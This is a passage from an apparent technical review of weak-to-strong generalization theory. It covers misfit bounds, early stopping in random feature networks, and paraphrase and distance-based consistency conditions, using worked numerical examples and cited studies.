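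The proof treats functions as points in space. The student is the available point closest to the teacher. By convexity, every point on the line from the student to the truth is also available, so a small step along this line cannot lead closer to the teacher. The angle at the student between the truth and the teacher is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the student's error (its squared distance to the truth) plus the misfit (its squared distance to the teacher).

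With finite data and an imperfect representation, the inequality holds only up to extra error terms, which can be large. Charikar and colleagues trained a student on labels from eight different teachers to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The student's error exceeded the supposed upper limit, the teacher's error minus the misfit, in all eight cases, by 0.04 to 0.17, with errors between 1.07 and 1.24. In a similar test on solubility in water, the limit was negative for four of the eight teachers, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula was still useful for choosing between students, because the student with the lowest calculated limit had the lowest error in both tests.

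The theorem does not predict how a student will label paraphrases, and it allows the student to give different labels to paraphrases of the same text. Suppose a dataset consists of two wordings of one review, and a score above zero means a positive label. The student can raise one score above the true value only by lowering the other by the same amount.

| | First wording | Second wording | Mean squared error |
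|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher | −2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Student | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The student's squared error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the misfit, 2.25. But the student gives the two wordings different labels and repeats the teacher's mistake on the first. So under this theory, an inconsistent student can improve on its teacher's squared error without correcting any pseudolabels.

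*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It shows that the student's cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is lower than the teacher's by at least the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, up to a small error term. The student must minimise the KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction, and its prediction must be a weighted average of many classification layers, for example 100. The result does not directly cover students trained in the ordinary way, and cross-entropy can also fall without any label changing.

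### Stopping before the student learns the errors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can improve on its teacher without pretraining. Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. The teacher has few units and learns from true labels. The student has many more units and learns from the teacher's predictions, but its training stops early.

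Early stopping helps because the student learns some components of the teacher's function faster than others. After time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with speed ψ. If the true function lies in fast components and most of the teacher's error lies in slow ones, a well-timed stop keeps the true function and leaves out most of the error.

For example, suppose the true function has a mean square of 1 and the teacher has a squared error of 0.10. If the teacher fits the true function as well as its few units allow, it reproduces 90% of it, and the missing 10% accounts for 0.01 of the error. The other 0.09 comes from false components, which are absent from the true function. Suppose the student learns the true component at speed 1 and the false ones at speed 0.01. At t = 5, it has learned 99.3% of the teacher's true component and 4.9% of the false ones, and its error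 is about 0.011. If training continues indefinitely, the error returns to 0.10.

The missing tenth of the true function also limits the improvement, because the student cannot learn it from the teacher's labels. In these models, the student's error cannot fall much below the square of the teacher's error. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find conditions under which the student reaches this limit. They also show that its error can stay above the limit when the true function combines components that need different stopping times.

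According to Medvedev and colleagues, similar limits hold for many other models, including some with pretrained features, so in those models a teacher that is barely better than chance cannot produce a student with a small error. But Wu and Sahai analyse a classification setting in which the teacher's labels are close to random guesses and the student can still become almost perfectly accurate.

A student can also improve on its teacher without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a gain for a student that chooses from the same functions as its teacher and trains to convergence. The gain requires a limit on a resource that both training stages share, tight enough to exclude the teacher's error but loose enough to admit the true signal.

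These theories are about numerical inputs, so applying them to paraphrases is an extrapolation. In the random-feature model with inputs on a sphere, the components learned fastest are smooth, meaning they change little between nearby inputs. If language models learn similarly, a student should be most consistent early in fine-tuning and change its answers between paraphrases more often as it learns the teacher's errors. Researchers could test this by measuring how often answers change at several points during training. In Burns and colleagues' preference task, the students' accuracy rose and then fell, which fits this pattern but doesn't directly measure consistency. An inconsistent student could still improve under this account, because the theorems only limit its average error.

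### Learning a hard pattern from easy examples

Shin and colleagues attribute the gain to inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. The basic idea doesn't require neighbourhoods.

They demonstrated the effect with artificial data and simple linear classifiers, hiding the hard features from the teacher. As they added inputs with both the easy and hard patterns, the student improved most on inputs with only the hard pattern. The student was at first less accurate than its teacher on inputs with only the easy pattern.

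However, the theorem behind this account keeps the consistency condition of Lang and colleagues. It requires expansion only from correctly labelled inputs with both patterns to mislabelled inputs with only the hard pattern. This narrows where expansion and consistency matter, but both are still needed.

Shin and colleagues also tested the idea with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student, on 19 datasets. They used an algorithm to estimate which inputs contain both patterns, and varied the share of these inputs in the training data. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share. On some datasets it approached the accuracy of a model trained on true labels, but on others it stayed near or below the teacher's.

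Cleaner labels may explain part of this rise. The algorithm assumes that an input has only the hard pattern if the teacher is unsure about it. Increasing the share of inputs with both patterns therefore also removes many of the labels most likely to be wrong.

This account makes the most specific prediction of the three about paraphrases. If a review says "horrible" and also complains of checking the time every five minutes, a successful student should keep its label when a paraphrase removes "horrible" but keeps the complaint. How the student reacts to other paraphrases matters less.

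The student could correct errors without passing this test every time. If it recognises the hard pattern in 70% of wordings and guesses between two labels on the rest, it is wrong on 15% of all wordings, the same error rate as the student with independent errors. A teacher that mislabels 30% of the same inputs would make twice as many errors.

### Choosing another neighbourhood

A defender of the consistency condition could argue that paraphrases are the wrong neighbours. The theorems of Lang and colleagues also hold if neighbours are defined as inputs whose vectors in the student's representation lie within distance r of each other.

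This makes consistency much easier to achieve. If the student is a linear classifier on these vectors, its label can differ between an input and a neighbour only when the input lies within r of the decision boundary. If 5% of inputs are that close, ρ is at most 5%, even when η is zero. A small enough r brings ρ close to zero for almost any student.

But a small r removes links between correctly labelled and mislabelled inputs. For negative film reviews, where the student must correct more than 55% of the teacher's errors, the guarantee can help only if more than 55% of the mislabelled reviews have a correctly labelled review within r. A larger r creates more links, but it also puts more inputs near the boundary and includes more neighbours whose true labels differ, so even a perfect student would label them differently.

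If fine-tuning changes the representation, the definition also becomes circular. A student that copies its teacher could move the mislabelled reviews far from the correctly labelled ones. It would then be consistent within every neighbourhood, but expansion would fail because c would be zero. Using the representation from before fine-tuning avoids this, but the fine-tuned student is then not guaranteed to treat nearby inputs alike.

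Training can enforce consistency over a chosen neighbourhood, as *DC-W2S* (2026) does for models that grade steps of biological reasoning. But its bound on robust generalisation concerns the loss on weak labels, so it doesn't show that the student will correct those labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the theorem that uses distances between features to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The student made fewer errors than its teacher. Its error was 0.17 and the calculated upper bound was 0.32, which the study presents as good agreement. But as with the film reviews, an error below the bound does not confirm the assumptions.

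Distance-based neighbourhoods are also harder to test on text. A paraphrase model can generate neighbours of a review, and people can check whether they mean the same thing. With a distance-based definition, researchers have to find real texts whose vectors lie within a distance r of the review's vector, and a sample may contain none even if the full distribution contains many. Lang and colleagues therefore assume a procedure that supplies a suitable neighbour for each input. The paraphrasing models they used for film reviews are not designed to produce texts within a given distance in another model's representation.

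The measured flip rates under paraphrase would also be much less relevant, because a paraphrase farther away than r would no longer count as a neighbour. Researchers would have to fix r first and then use the same r to measure both ρ and c. If they chose r after seeing which paraphrases change the student's label, they could exclude those paraphrases and make almost any student look consistent.
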